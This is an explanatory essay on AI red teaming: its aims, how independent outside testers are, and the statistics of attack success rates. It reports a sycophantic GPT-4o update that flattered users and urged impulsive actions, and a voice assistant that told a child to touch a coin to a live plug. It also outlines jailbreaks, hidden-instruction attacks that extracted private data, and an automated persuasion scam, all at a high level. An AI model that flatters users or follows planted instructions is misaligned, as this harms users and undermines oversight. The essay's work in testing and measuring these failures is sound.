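# The purposes of red teaming AI systems, and how they conflict when developers test their own models

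## What red teaming is, what it is for and who does it

Red teaming is the practice of deliberately trying to make an AI system fail, to find its failures before other people run into them or exploit them. A tester can catch the kind of flaw that appeared in an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind OpenAI's chatbot ChatGPT. The update, which OpenAI finished rolling out on 25 April 2025, made the model sycophantic. It flattered people, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. OpenAI explained in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) that its automated tests had looked good and that the small group of users who tried the update early had liked it. Some in-house experts, who spend time talking to each new model before launch, had reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI had no test aimed at sycophancy. It weighed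 the experts' concerns against the good test results and user feedback, launched the update, and began withdrawing it on 28 April.

OpenAI treats those hands-on checks as separate from red teaming, which it reserves for its most advanced models and risky new product features, so the company did not overrule a red team in this case. Still, the case shows that noticing a flaw and deciding how much it matters are separate jobs, though they are easy to confuse and OpenAI did both here.

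### From war games to AI

The term "red teaming" comes from military games. Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025), in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming*, trace it to the *Kriegsspiel* of the early nineteenth-century Prussian army, a tabletop exercise in which blue pieces stood for Prussian forces and red pieces for the enemy. The RAND Corporation, a research institute, kept the colours in the simulations it ran for the US government during the Cold War, with red as the Soviet Union. In the 1980s the National Security Agency applied the idea to computing by having independent evaluators act as attackers against classified systems to find weaknesses that needed repair. The military also came to use the term more broadly. In the Defense Science Board's *The Role and Status of DoD Red Teaming Activities* (2003), a task force advising the Pentagon counted devil's advocates and advisory boards as red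 teams, alongside mock enemies. By the task force's account, an enterprise sets up all of these teams to challenge its own plans and assumptions.

Writers on AI adopted the idea with little change. *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, 2020) describes a red team exercise as a structured search for "flaws and vulnerabilities" in a plan, an organisation or a technical system, often by dedicated teams that think and work like attackers. In the US, President Biden's *Executive Order 14110* (2023) defines AI red teaming in very similar terms, as a structured effort to find flaws and vulnerabilities in an AI system, but adds that it is often done under controlled conditions and "in collaboration with developers of AI".

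Brundage and colleagues did not mention collaboration with developers in their definition. Including it in the order makes the developer a normal participant in the test of its own product. This is practical, since only the developer can provide a model that it has not yet released, but it also means that the party with the most to lose from a bad result helps to arrange the test. The word "often" makes collaboration usual under the order but not required, which leaves room for people who test without the developer's help. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy pointed out that the order's definition also reaches well beyond security, and that the testing need not involve adversarial attacks at all.

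President Trump revoked the order in January 2025, but Majumdar and colleagues still gave a lightly reworded version of its definition, including collaboration with developers, as the field's working definition. A later order also relies on cooperation. According to WSGR Data Advisor, a law firm's website, it directs the creation of a framework under which developers of the most advanced models can voluntarily submit them for government review before release.

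### Four aims

The fullest statement by a developer of what red teaming is for comes from Ahmad, Agarwal and colleagues (2024), in *OpenAI's Approach to External Red Teaming for AI Models and Systems*. They describe how the company has used outside testers since it launched the image generator DALL-E 2 in 2022, and they list four goals:

- Discovery of novel risks: finding dangers that arrive with new abilities, new kinds of input and output, or changes in a model's behaviour.
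- Stress testing of mitigations: looking for inputs or attacks that get past the protections on a model or product.
- Domain expertise: bringing in people who know a field such as medicine, law or a region's politics, and who can judge answers that a general tester could not.
- Independent assessment: inviting independent experts to contribute to the assessment of risk, which strengthens trust in the results "by reducing real or perceived conflicts of interest".

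A conflict of interest is a stake in the result that could influence what a tester looks for, finds or reports. A company about to launch a product has one. The words "real or perceived" cover two problems with different remedies. A perceived conflict may fade once outsiders' names appear beside the results, but reducing a real one requires giving the outsiders some freedom to choose what they examine and to tell others what they find. Ahmad and colleagues offer outsiders "input", while OpenAI still makes the assessment itself. But they add that red teaming needs to go together with thresholds set by someone outside the company, and with ways of holding developers accountable for the risks that testers discover.

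Independence also has a different history from the other aims. In 2020 Brundage and colleagues proposed audits by independent third parties to address doubts about a developer's incentive to report accurately on itself. They described red teaming as a way for an organisation to use internal resources to discover its own weaknesses. The Defense Science Board had credited red teams with guarding against bias and conflict of interest, but for the benefit of leaders who wanted honest advice. Ahmad and colleagues also want red teaming to earn public trust, but the public cannot hear the red team's advice directly, as those leaders could.

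Their list is one company's account, and the field has not agreed on another. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (2025), which argues for public red teaming, describes the main objective as coverage, meaning a view of every way a system could do harm. It also concedes that AI red teaming lacks a coherent theoretical foundation.

### Insiders, contractors and outsiders

Ahmad and colleagues divide testers into internal red teams, which work for the company, and external ones, which do not. *FLARE-AI* (Longpre, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), a paper about how people report flaws in AI systems, distinguishes first-party testing, done in-house; second-party testing, done by people under contract to the developer; and third-party testing, which is independent. It credits third-party testing with a larger pool of testers, wider coverage, a quicker response to new problems and no conflicts of interest.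 The term "external" covers both contractors and independent researchers, so it gives little indication of whether a tester is independent of the developer.

A developer can control much of a red-teaming campaign even when every tester comes from outside. A campaign is a single red-teaming effort with a set scope, group of testers and period of time. In the process that Ahmad and colleagues describe, OpenAI first chooses the testers, based on its open questions about the model and on a threat model, which is a statement of who might cause what harm to whom, and by what means. Internal teams generally choose the first areas to test, because they know the model and have seen the early results, though the outside testers may then refine or widen the list. OpenAI also chooses the version of the model, supplies the interface, writes the instructions and usually prescribes the format for findings.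 When the campaign ends, its staff decide whether each troubling example breaks an existing company policy and, if no policy applies, whether to write one. Longpre and colleagues define a flaw as something that lets a system violate an explicit or implicit policy. Under that definition, whoever writes the policy has a good deal of control over what counts as a flaw.

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) sets out the company's terms for what it calls third-party assessors. They sign non-disclosure agreements, and the published contract extracts refer to the assessor as "Supplier". OpenAI offers all of them compensation, which some decline, and never makes payment depend on the result. It reviews and approves what they publish, for confidentiality and factual accuracy. A developer can therefore choose, brief and pay an outside expert, and also approve what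 the expert publishes. On the scale that Longpre and colleagues use, an expert who takes the money and works under the contract is a second party, even if the developer says "third-party". This doesn't make the expert dishonest, and a company has sound reasons to keep an unreleased model confidential.

A single scale from first party to third party does not describe some testers well, because who pays, who picks the questions and who controls publication can each vary separately. METR, a research organisation that evaluates advanced AI models, states in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it accepts no compensation for its risk assessments, though companies give it access to models and free use of them. In June 2026, METR published what it called an independent external evaluation of OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol (METR, 2026). It had worked under a non-disclosure agreement,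 and OpenAI's communications and legal staff had to approve the text. METR reported that their review changed none of its conclusions. It also told readers that OpenAI would have had the legal right to block conclusions about risk that relied on non-public information, and that they should not treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. METR was therefore independent in its finances and methods, but only partly independent in what it could publish.

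Internal red teams also vary in how independent they are. The Defense Science Board admired a US Navy programme, begun in the early 1970s, that looked for ways an enemy might find and threaten the Navy's own missile submarines. Its staff had access to the details of the submarine force and were free to criticise it. They also had a fair amount of independence, because they answered to a senior official outside the chain of command that ran the submarines.

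These distinctions matter in practice because governments rely on the labels. In its *NAAIMES Best Practice Document* (2026), the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, a group of nine countries and the European Union, describes third-party evaluators as crucial to trusted adoption of advanced AI. How much trust such an evaluator can support depends on which of the arrangements above "third-party" refers to.

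### What testers receive and what the public reads

A red team may test a model or a system. A model is the trained statistical core, and a system combines one or more models with the software, hardware, data inputs and interface that make them usable. For example, a language model wrote the requests that the image generator DALL-E 3 received, and OpenAI wanted the language model to refuse or rewrite any prompt that broke company policy before the image model acted on it. Testing the image model alone reveals nothing about this screening, while testing only the finished product may not reveal what the image model would draw without it.

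Majumdar and colleagues use "system" even more broadly, to include the people and decisions around a product from its conception to its retirement. They criticize AI red teams for concentrating on the model and neglecting the rest. Their kind of red team would begin by asking whether a problem needs AI at all, and testers brought in when a model is nearly finished are too late to ask that.

A safeguard, or mitigation, is anything a developer adds to a model or product to reduce harm, such as the screen in front of DALL-E 3. Some safeguards are part of the model, such as training it to refuse certain requests, while others surround it, such as filters, monitoring and account bans. Developers often use test results to decide which safeguards to add, and then need to test those safeguards too. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) describes how several companies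 added safeguards to new models in 2025 after pre-release tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

Developers keep changing a model during testing, so testers receive a snapshot that may differ from the version the public gets. More than 100 external red teamers tested GPT-4o over several months before OpenAI launched it. OpenAI's entry in the OECD's *Pilot for the Hiroshima AI Reporting Framework 2.0* records that they had snapshots from different stages of training, with safeguards at different stages of completion. A flaw in an early snapshot may be gone by release, and a finding of no flaws may not hold for the released model. The right snapshot depends on the aim of the test. The problem continues after launch, since companies frequently update their systems without giving outside assessors access to repeat their work, according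 to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026).

Most readers learn about a model's red teaming from its system card, the document that a developer publishes with the model to describe its tests and risks. Ahmad and colleagues mention that a developer might choose to disclose which versions the testers had, what they tested, their backgrounds, and selected examples that influenced decisions. System cards differ a good deal in how they describe third-party involvement, and *Frontier AI Auditing* lists missing details of method as a common fault. Findings can lose detail when testers report to the developer, and again when the developer reports to the public.

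### One team or several

In 2024 Ahmad and colleagues placed all four aims under the heading of external red teaming. By November 2025 OpenAI was describing a division of the work in which outside laboratories run independent evaluations with their own methods, other assessors review the company's methodology, and subject-matter experts try out realistic tasks in their fields. It distinguished red teaming from expert probing, describing red teaming as an exercise that stress-tests safeguards in detail and supplies data for building evaluations. OpenAI did not present this division as a response to any conflict between the aims, and it may just have been a convenient way to organise the work.

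The Defense Science Board thought that a red team's independence can conflict with its usefulness, and that running one well is largely a matter of managing the trade-off between independence and interaction. A team that works closely with the people it is challenging may end up trying to guess what its sponsor wants to hear, while one that keeps its distance may miss what matters and become, in the task force's words, "just another sideline critic". AI developers face the same trade-off with a commercial product at stake and a public that wants reassurance about it. Can one team serve all four aims, and what does the assessment lose if that team also builds the system?

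## How each aim shapes a test, and where the aims collide

Software engineers faced an older form of this problem. In *Evaluating Testing Methods by Delivered Reliability*, Frankl, Hamlet and colleagues (1998) distinguished two reasons for testing a program. In debug testing, people look for defects so that programmers can remove them. In operational testing, they run the program on the mix of inputs it will meet in normal use and wait for failures. Debug testers choose inputs they expect to cause failures, so their results give no defensible estimate of how reliable the program is after repair. Operational testing does give such an estimate, but it may do less to improve the program. The paper's calculations favoured neither method in general. A method that is very good at finding failures can still leave the program less reliable than the other method would, if it mostly finds failures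 that users would rarely meet.

Red teaming for discovery resembles debug testing, but an outsider needs something closer to operational testing to learn how safe a finished model is. Developers often use one campaign for both. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) describes a single external campaign for its o1 models that covered resistance to jailbreaks (prompts written to bypass a model's safeguards), real-world attack planning, safe use in the natural sciences, and the models' ability to do AI research.

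### Which version the testers get

To help developers match the snapshot to the aim, Ahmad and colleagues compare four levels of access:

| Version | What testers can learn | What they cannot learn |
|---|---|---|
| Before release, no safeguards | The model's emerging abilities, and its risks before anyone adds protection | How safe the product will be, and often the full extent of its abilities |
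| Before release, partial safeguards | Whether trained refusals work, and what later training has added | How safe the product will be |
| Before release, safeguards on model and system | Whether some of the surrounding protections work too | How well the company will detect misuse and enforce its policies, if those parts are still missing |
| After release | How the whole product behaves, including enforcement and connected tools | Anything in time to protect the first users |

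The versions that reveal most about the finished product arrive last, when the developer has the least time to change course.

A very early snapshot, like the one in the top row of the table, lacks safeguards, but it also lacks post-training, the stage in which developers teach a model to follow instructions and refuse harmful ones. This makes it awkward to use, and testers may underestimate what the finished model could do for someone who got past its safeguards. Testers can better simulate that situation with a "helpful-only" model, which developers train to answer any request, including harmful ones. OpenAI has let outside organisations test models for cyber and biological risks both with and without safeguards. Comparing the results shows how much of the danger the safeguards remove.

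Giving outside testers a model without safeguards also carries risks. In 2026, after incidents during outside cyber evaluations of its models, OpenAI announced a review of its approach to third-party testing, including how it assesses requests for lowered safeguards or internet access.

### What each aim requires

The snapshot is one of several choices, and the four aims pull most of them in different directions:

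| Aim | Testers | Snapshot | Instructions | When to stop | Result | Main readers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discovery | People with varied backgrounds | Early, then again after big changes | Open | New kinds of failure dry up, or time does | A list of kinds of failure | The developer's researchers |
| Stress testing | Skilled attackers | All planned safeguards switched on | A named harm, attacker and budget | The budget runs out | Working attacks and their cost; a rate if the attack set allows one | Safeguard engineers and those who approve the launch |
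| Domain expertise | Specialists, sometimes with novices as subjects | Helpful-only for dangerous knowledge; the product for everyday advice | Realistic tasks and a briefing | The tasks are complete | Judgements of accuracy, severity and added ability | Those who set risk levels |
| Independent assessment | People with no stake in the launch | The release candidate, plus a less protected version | The assessor's own | The assessor has enough evidence, or reports a shortfall | Whether the developer's claims hold | Regulators and the public |

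When the aim is discovery, testers need freedom to explore. Ahmad and colleagues write that exploratory testers often receive open-ended instructions and can test the model as they choose, while structured testing may fix the domains, threat models and format for findings in advance. A chat window also encourages exploration, while a data-labelling screen directs testers to specific tasks. Testers who tried GPT-4o's spoken conversation found that the model would sometimes answer in an imitation of the user's own voice, which a structured test of, say, its refusals would not have been designed to detect.

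Microsoft's red team makes a similar point about ready-made tests. In *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products*, Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues (2025) argue that red teaming differs from safety benchmarking because a benchmark measures harms that somebody has already described. When the team began to worry that newer language models might be unusually persuasive, its members talked a model into accepting a scammer's objective, gave it a list of persuasion techniques, and connected it to speech software so it could talk with a victim. They showed that someone could assemble an automated scam from available parts. They did not estimate how often the scam would succeed, which was unnecessary for discovery.

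Discovery has no natural end, so testing usually stops at a deadline, which can narrow the search. *Red-Teaming for Generative AI* (Feffer, Sinha and colleagues, 2024) surveyed six red-teaming exercises and found that some testers with limited time kept returning to the same area of risk because harmful answers were easy to get there. Harder areas may have gone untested. Time limits ranged from thirty minutes to two weeks in the exercises reviewed in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions* (Feffer, Qian and colleagues, 2026).

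A stress test needs a more specific brief. OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends matching the test to the attacker that the safeguards are supposed to stop. If a developer claims that its model can resist experts, testers should try the strongest attack that an expert could plausibly carry out within a stated budget. Testing only simple prompts would not support that claim, and an unrealistically large budget could exaggerate the danger. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body, followed roughly this approach with GPT-5.5. Its experts found a jailbreak that worked on all the malicious cyber requests OpenAI had supplied, then used a coding tool to build software that reapplied the jailbreak at every turn of a longer task.

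The budget also affects how to read the result. When the same institute separately tested hacking ability, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens (the units of text a model processes) improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at the top budget. A score from such a test is therefore a lower bound on what the model can do, and OpenAI recommends that evaluators label it as one.

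Stress testers also need access to the surrounding system, because an attack can depend on more than the model. In one Microsoft operation, testers used prompts in a language with little training data to discover the names of internal functions. They then planted hidden instructions that made the system write a script to run those functions, and executed the script to extract private user data. A test of the model alone would have missed most of these steps.

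OpenAI brought domain expertise to its tests of ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 by asking specialists to try their own biological scenarios on a helpful-only model and score how much it would help a novice compared with an expert like themselves. The scores are valuable, but they are experts' estimates of a novice's progress, made without watching a novice try. In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) object that red-teaming exercises end as soon as harmful content appears, and that reports rarely compare that content with what a motivated person could do using a search engine.

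Vaccaro and colleagues propose to measure "uplift", the extra ability a model gives its user, with at least three conditions: people working without AI but with ordinary tools, the AI working by itself, and people working with the AI. Dividing the third group's performance by the first's gives the uplift ratio. A ratio of 1 means the model added nothing, and a ratio of 5 means people did five times as well with it. If nobody can do the task without AI, the ratio becomes infinite, which they treat as a warning that the model may have created a new capability. The study needs safe stand-in tasks because asking volunteers to make a weapon would be unethical, and it is uncertain how well those tasks predict performance on the real one. Experts make poor subjects for an experiment about novices, but they are still essential for designing the tasks and grading the work.

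For an independent assessment, outsiders need to choose their own questions and have access to a version close to the one the public will get. According to a summary by the Future of Life Institute (2025), a non-profit organisation that tracks AI companies' safety practices, companies that sign the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI must have qualified independent evaluators assess their models for systemic risk. This requirement doesn't apply if a model is comparably safe to one already assessed, or if the company cannot secure evaluators after reasonable efforts. Companies must give the evaluators access to their models, including the versions with the fewest safeguards.

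Sometimes outsiders can do more by checking the developer's method than by repeating its tests. Before OpenAI released its open-weight gpt-oss models, which anyone can download and modify, it retrained them to see how dangerous a malicious user could make them. Few organisations outside the large AI companies could run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside assessors to review the method and the results over several weeks. It changed its procedure in response to some recommendations and published its reasons for rejecting others. The review was a real check on OpenAI's reasoning, but the assessors still had to rely on experiments that OpenAI ran.

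### What a count of failures can support

Suppose a developer is about to release a chatbot and wants to know how easily people can make it misbehave. This example and its numbers are invented.

Staff draw 1,000 attacks at random from a catalogue of 100,000 known attacks and try each once. The chatbot withstands every one. The failure rate across the whole catalogue may still be above zero, because the draw may have missed the attacks that work. If the rate were *p*, the chance of seeing no failures in 1,000 draws would be (1 − *p*)^1000, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.003. The developer can therefore put a 95% upper bound of about 3 in 1,000 on the failure rate, for that catalogue only.

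Medical researchers use the same shortcut, called the rule of three. If a trial of *n* patients turns up no cases of a side effect, the upper bound on its rate is about 3/*n*. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for people who compile medical evidence, also tells them to ask how thoroughly the investigators looked for harm. The same question applies to the chatbot, because a bigger sample will not help if the software that grades its answers overlooks harmful ones.

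Skilled attackers working by hand find 40 prompts that defeat the chatbot. Engineers retrain it on those prompts and run them again, and none succeed. Different testers then write 200 new prompts aimed at the same harms, and 12 (6%) succeed.

The rerun shows that the engineers fixed the 40 failures, but it can't be used to estimate how often other prompts will work, because the engineers designed the repair around those 40. Frankl and colleagues describe a repair as removing a "failure region", the set of inputs that stop failing after a given change. A repair that covers a wide region around the 40 prompts would score 0 out of 40, but so would one that covers little more than the prompts themselves. Only the results on the fresh prompts can distinguish the two. Allowing for chance, those results suggest a failure rate between 3% and 10% for the kind of prompts those testers write. This is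 consistent with the bound of 0.3% from the catalogue, which covers old attacks that the developer may well have trained against.

Finally, explorers with no set task spend two weeks with the chatbot and report nine kinds of failure that nobody had listed. This may be the most useful finding of all, but it can't be used to estimate how often the chatbot fails, because the explorers didn't sample their attempts from a defined set and chose each one based on the last. It is also impossible to infer how many kinds of failure they missed.

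Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, calculates that a model that produces no harmful answers on the 520 prompts of AdvBench, a widely used test set, has an upper bound of 0.57% on its failure rate, or about one in 174. By the same calculation, a tester who wants no more than a 5% chance of passing a model that fails once in 100 attempts needs 299 prompts. That rises to 2,995 prompts for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts, and to nearly 300,000 for one in 100,000. The largest of the eight test sets that Kaur reviewed has 2,100 prompts. A clean result on a set of that size is good evidence against common failures but almost none against rare catastrophic ones.

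Those figures apply when the prompts are roughly independent, which they often are not. Suppose testers write prompts in families of 25 paraphrases, with a modest correlation of 0.1 between results within a family. By the standard correction, 1,000 of these prompts provide about as much information as 290 independent ones.

Attempts are also easy to miscount. Anthropic's report on its Claude 2 model described four harmful results among 328 prompts, a rate of 1.2%. But the company had sampled five responses to each prompt, 1,640 in all, and did not report how many of those were harmful. The rate per response matters most to users, because each response could reach one of them.

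### When an attack success rate is a measurement

The 0 out of 40 and 12 out of 200 in the invented example are attack success rates, meaning the share of attempts in a defined set that produced the harmful behaviour sought. In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) explain what else must be true before a reader can treat such a rate as a measurement of safety. Their argument depends on distinguishing the rate a tester obtains from what the tester wants to know, which is the probability that an attack succeeds under a particular threat model.

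An attack success rate estimates a well-defined quantity only if someone has specified what counts as success, which harmful goals the test should represent, what resources and knowledge the attacker has, and how to combine repeated attempts at the same goal. The rate then measures that quantity to the extent that the test prompts represent the chosen goals and the judge, human or automated, applies the definition of success correctly. Before comparing two rates, a reader has to check that they estimate comparable quantities.

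Published studies fail on each of these points, and repeated attempts cause some of the largest errors. One research team reported that its attack on a version of Meta's Llama 2 model succeeded for 89% of harmful requests, against 31% for a rival method. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the team sampled 392 responses to each request for its own method and picked the most promising, but sampled only one for the rival. If a request has a 1% chance of success on a single try, the chance of at least one success in 392 tries is 1 − 0.99^392, or about 98%. Chouldechova and colleagues also sent harmful requests to a smaller Llama 2 model 50 times each, with no jailbreak and with the randomness of its answers turned up, and got a harmful answer at least once for 83% of requests.

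The threat model should determine which way of counting to use, and the report has to state that threat model. An attacker who can retry many times cares about the best of many attempts, while a single attempt is more relevant if the system bans people after one suspicious request.

The prompts can also be flawed. A set of 160 supposedly harmful requests included one for tips on using adult dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judged that only one of the set's ten requests about political activities would clearly violate OpenAI's policy if the model complied. A high success rate on this set partly means that the model answers reasonable questions.

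Errors by the judge are harder to see. If the true success rate is α, the expected reported rate is

(share of real successes the judge catches) × α + (share of harmless answers it wrongly flags) × (1 − α).

Chouldechova and colleagues describe two systems that both fail half the time, with a judge that scores about 80% of each system's answers correctly. The measured failure rates can still be 60% for one system and 46% for the other, because the judge overcounts failures in the first and undercounts them in the second. A developer could choose the system that looks safer and gain no safety. Using the same judge for both systems doesn't prevent this, so testers need to check its errors on each system separately.

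Exploratory red teaming can still be scientific. Chouldechova and colleagues accept that some red teaming serves as an "existence proof", which shows that a failure is possible without trying to quantify it. One reproducible attack is enough for that. But it is a mistake to count the attacks afterwards and present the total as a measure of the model's safety.

Kaur adds that if an expert writes a hundred prompts, adapting each to the last, they count as one trial rather than a hundred. A single trial can still be strong evidence. If a team would break 90% of unsafe models but only 10% of acceptably safe ones, its failure to break a new model multiplies the odds that the model is safe by nine. Kaur calculates that a fixed test for a failure that occurs once in 1,000 attempts would need about 4,400 prompts to improve the odds as much. If the team would break 85% of the safe models, being unable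 to break the new one multiplies the odds by only 1.5. Kaur chose these percentages for illustration. To measure real ones, a developer would have to try the team on models whose safety it already knew, and Kaur finds that almost no laboratory reports having done so.

### Collisions that separate tests can settle

The conflict over snapshots is the easiest to resolve, since testers can work on more than one. OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute that outside assessors of its o3 model received both early checkpoints and the final launch candidates. OpenAI also says that experts from the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation used early access to ChatGPT Agent to understand how the system was built, and later red-teamed the released version.

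Developers can also alternate between exploration and measurement. Open-ended testing of DALL-E 3 exposed weaknesses around misleading images, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI then had GPT-4 generate many more prompts from the testers' prompts, turning some of the discoveries into an automated test that the company could repeat on later versions. The test gives a failure rate, which open-ended testing could not, but only for variations on what the testers happened to find. A large test built from a few prompts is also prone to near-duplicates.

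Repair and measurement need a stricter separation. In the invented example, the developer could have set aside some of the attackers' prompts at random before the engineers saw any of them, then used these to check the repair. But each prompt set aside is a known way to make the chatbot misbehave. The developer can delay repairing a trivial flaw, but it could hardly leave one that reveals a recipe for a toxin just to keep its measurement unbiased. Once it has measured and repaired those failures too, it needs new prompts to test the next version.

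Kaur suggests that independent bodies keep such prompts and control access to them. This would protect the measurement, because the developer could not train on prompts it had not seen. But a developer that sees only its score learns much less about what to fix. Even with two separate tests, someone has to decide how much the people measuring the model may tell the people fixing it.

### Collisions that remain

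Splitting the work between tests only partly prevents briefings from narrowing what testers look for. A biologist who has never used a language model needs to know what it can do, how to use it and what the developer wants to find out, and each of these directs attention to some risks over others. Feffer, Qian and colleagues conclude that instructions implicitly limit which harms an exercise can reveal. A developer could let experts explore freely before briefing them, or brief only half the group. But it chose those experts because of the risks it already had in mind. A company that recruits virologists will learn about viruses, but however it arranges its tests, it can't recruit a specialist in a danger that nobody has thought of. Letting testers widen the list of topics, as OpenAI does, helps only if those testers can see what is missing.

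Secrecy is a harder problem, and more testing can't solve it, because the findings the public most needs to know can also be the ones criminals most want. Independent assessment earns trust when outsiders can inspect the evidence, yet Ahmad and colleagues warn that revealing a little-known jailbreak can speed up misuse. In the 2024 survey, Feffer and colleagues found that organisations withheld the specifics of harmful behaviour when they tested for risks to national security. An assessor can sometimes publish the threat model, the number of attempts and the rate while withholding the prompts, or show the prompts only to a regulator. Readers then have to trust whoever decides what to withhold, and disputes over who decides are common.

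Helping a developer can also conflict with judging it. Feffer and colleagues cite earlier writers on red teaming who insisted that it "is not an audit" and that treating it as one may lead people to share less about vulnerabilities. Engineers have good reason to show a friendly red team the parts of a system that worry them most, but less reason to do so if the result will appear in a public assessment. If one team helps the developer and another assesses it, engineers can speak candidly to the first, but the second will lack some of what they said. If the developer passes that information on, the engineers may tell the red team less next time. Separating the teams also doesn't remove any stake that the testers themselves have in the result.

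A release date puts pressure on all four aims, and running separate tests adds to it because each test needs people, computing power and time. Ahmad and colleagues already describe external red teaming as too expensive for some organisations to run at scale. A developer can begin discovery months ahead and continue after launch, as the bottom row of the access table allows, but the final check has to wait until the system is complete. If that check reveals a serious flaw, the engineers need time to repair it, and the testers then need fresh prompts and more time to check whether the repair worked.

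## Arguments for and against developers testing their own systems

A developer that finds a serious flaw just before release has to delay the release or accept the flaw. Because the developer bears the losses from a delay, while much of the harm from a flaw falls on other people, it has a reason to search for flaws less thoroughly than the public would want. A developer's stake can distort a test in at least five other ways, most of which can happen without bad faith.

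| Distortion | Does it need bad faith? | Aims it damages most | Evidence that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Too little searching | No, ordinary budgeting is enough | Discovery, stress testing | Testing that stops while testers are still finding serious flaws |
| Shared blind spots | No, testers cannot see what they miss | Discovery, domain expertise | Many new flaws when people of another background test the same model |
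| Motivated reasoning | No, people rarely notice it in themselves | Domain expertise, independent assessment | A different verdict when people who don't know the developer judge the same results |
| Control of scope and timing | Rarely | Independent assessment, stress testing | Planned tests that the developer dropped or cut short |
| Selective reporting | Sometimes | Independent assessment | Gaps between a list of tests drawn up in advance and the published results |
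| Training on the test | No, repairing known failures is enough | Stress testing, independent assessment | More failures on fresh prompts than on old ones |

### When to stop searching

As a made-up example, suppose one more hour of testing has a 2% chance of finding a serious flaw. Fixing the flaw would prevent 100 units of harm, 30 of which the developer would bear through lost customers and lawsuits. It would also delay the release, at a cost of 20 units.

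If the tester finds the flaw, the developer gains 30 − 20 = 10 and society as a whole gains 100 − 20 = 80. The hour is worth 0.02 × 10 = 0.2 to the developer and 0.02 × 80 = 1.6 to society. If an hour of testing costs 0.5, the developer stops, even though another hour would bring society more than three times its cost.

Flaws usually get harder to find as testing goes on. In this example, the developer would stop once the chance of finding one fell below 5% an hour, while society would want testing to continue until the chance fell to about 0.6% an hour. A manager could make the developer's decision openly, using accurate figures.

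The result depends heavily on the developer's share of the harm. If the developer bore 45 instead of 30, it would break even on the hour. If it bore less than 20, it would lose money by fixing the flaw, so it would have no financial reason to look for it. It might even prefer not to know about the flaw if a record of that knowledge would count against it in court.

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* argues that companies have less incentive to invest in safety when harms are diffuse, delayed or hard to trace. It gives the example of people whose likenesses appear in fake intimate images, who suffer harm that the developer does not. It also warns that a company that delays a release for more testing may lose customers to a less cautious rival. Its predecessor, the *International AI Safety Report* (2025), acknowledged that direct studies of safety investment in the AI market were lacking,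 and relied on economic theory and evidence from other industries.

But customers can give developers a reason to make their systems safer. Tsoy (2026), in *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment*, models a company that supplies a language model to several competing firms. The supplier decides how much to spend on safety and then bargains with each firm over its fee. Even if nobody blames or sues the supplier for accidents, it gains from making the language model safer, because accidents cost the firms money and they will pay more to avoid them. But it may still spend too little, because it does not receive the full value of the improvement. The analysis covers lower-impact errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving unqualified legal advice, and leaves out catastrophic risks. It counts harm to bystanders only to the extent that the firms lose reputation or pay penalties for it.

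The theory therefore supports the prediction that developers will test less than society would want, but gives little indication of how much less. Companies' own records could help measure the gap. If testers were still finding serious problems at a high rate when testing stopped, the developer probably stopped too soon.

### When teams miss the same flaws

More hours of testing help less if the testers keep looking for the same kinds of failure. Williams and Scurrell (2026), in *The Watchtower Imperative*, argue that in-house red teams consist mostly of adult technical professionals, who test for failures they can imagine from their own position. A security researcher may recognise a prompt as manipulation where a child would see an ordinary conversation. In December 2021 a voice assistant told a ten-year-old to touch a coin to a live plug. Brundage and colleagues argued in 2020 that people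 who did not help build a system may find it easier to think like an attacker.

Blind spots also make it hard to estimate how many flaws remain. Suppose a model has 50 flaws, though nobody knows the number. One team finds 30, another finds 20, and 12 flaws appear on both lists. Ecologists use this kind of overlap to estimate animal populations, with a method called capture–recapture:

*N* = *n*₁ × *n*₂ / *m*

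Here *n*₁ and *n*₂ are the numbers of flaws that the first and second teams found, *m* is the number that both found, and *N* is the estimated total. The first team found 12 of the second team's 20 flaws, or 60%. If the second team's list is a fair sample, the first team's 30 flaws are about 60% of the total, which is therefore about 30 / 0.6 = 50. Together the teams have found 38 different flaws, which leaves 12 of the estimated 50 still to be found.

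Now suppose the teams again find 30 and 20 flaws, but they think alike, and 18 of the flaws they find are the same. The formula gives 30 × 20 / 18, or about 33. The teams have found 32 different flaws, so only about one seems to be left, when 18 actually remain.

The formula assumes that the flaws stay the same, so nobody can repair or update the model until both teams finish. Testers must also be able to tell when two reports describe the same flaw, which is difficult when one weakness shows up in hundreds of prompts. Most importantly, a flaw's chance of appearing on one list must not depend on whether it appears on the other. Even if the teams never meet, flaws that are easy to find will appear on both lists, which makes the estimate too low. The estimate can also be too high if the teams search different areas. If the developer had sent one team to test biology and the other to test hacking,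 and they shared only 6 flaws, the formula would give 100.

The formula does not depend on who employs the teams. Two outside firms that recruit from the same few laboratories could overlap as much as two in-house teams, and a developer could hire people with unusual backgrounds. *A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) distinguishes searching a known threat model efficiently from widening it, and suggests judging the widening by how quickly testers raise kinds of harm that nobody had catalogued. It favours lasting participation by people from outside the developer population, and notes that goodwill did not correct a similar gap in medicine. In 1993, a US Food and Drug Administration guideline made the study of sex differences in drug trials a standing expectation. A developer could also check its testers by planting several kinds of known flaws in a test version and counting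 how many each team finds.

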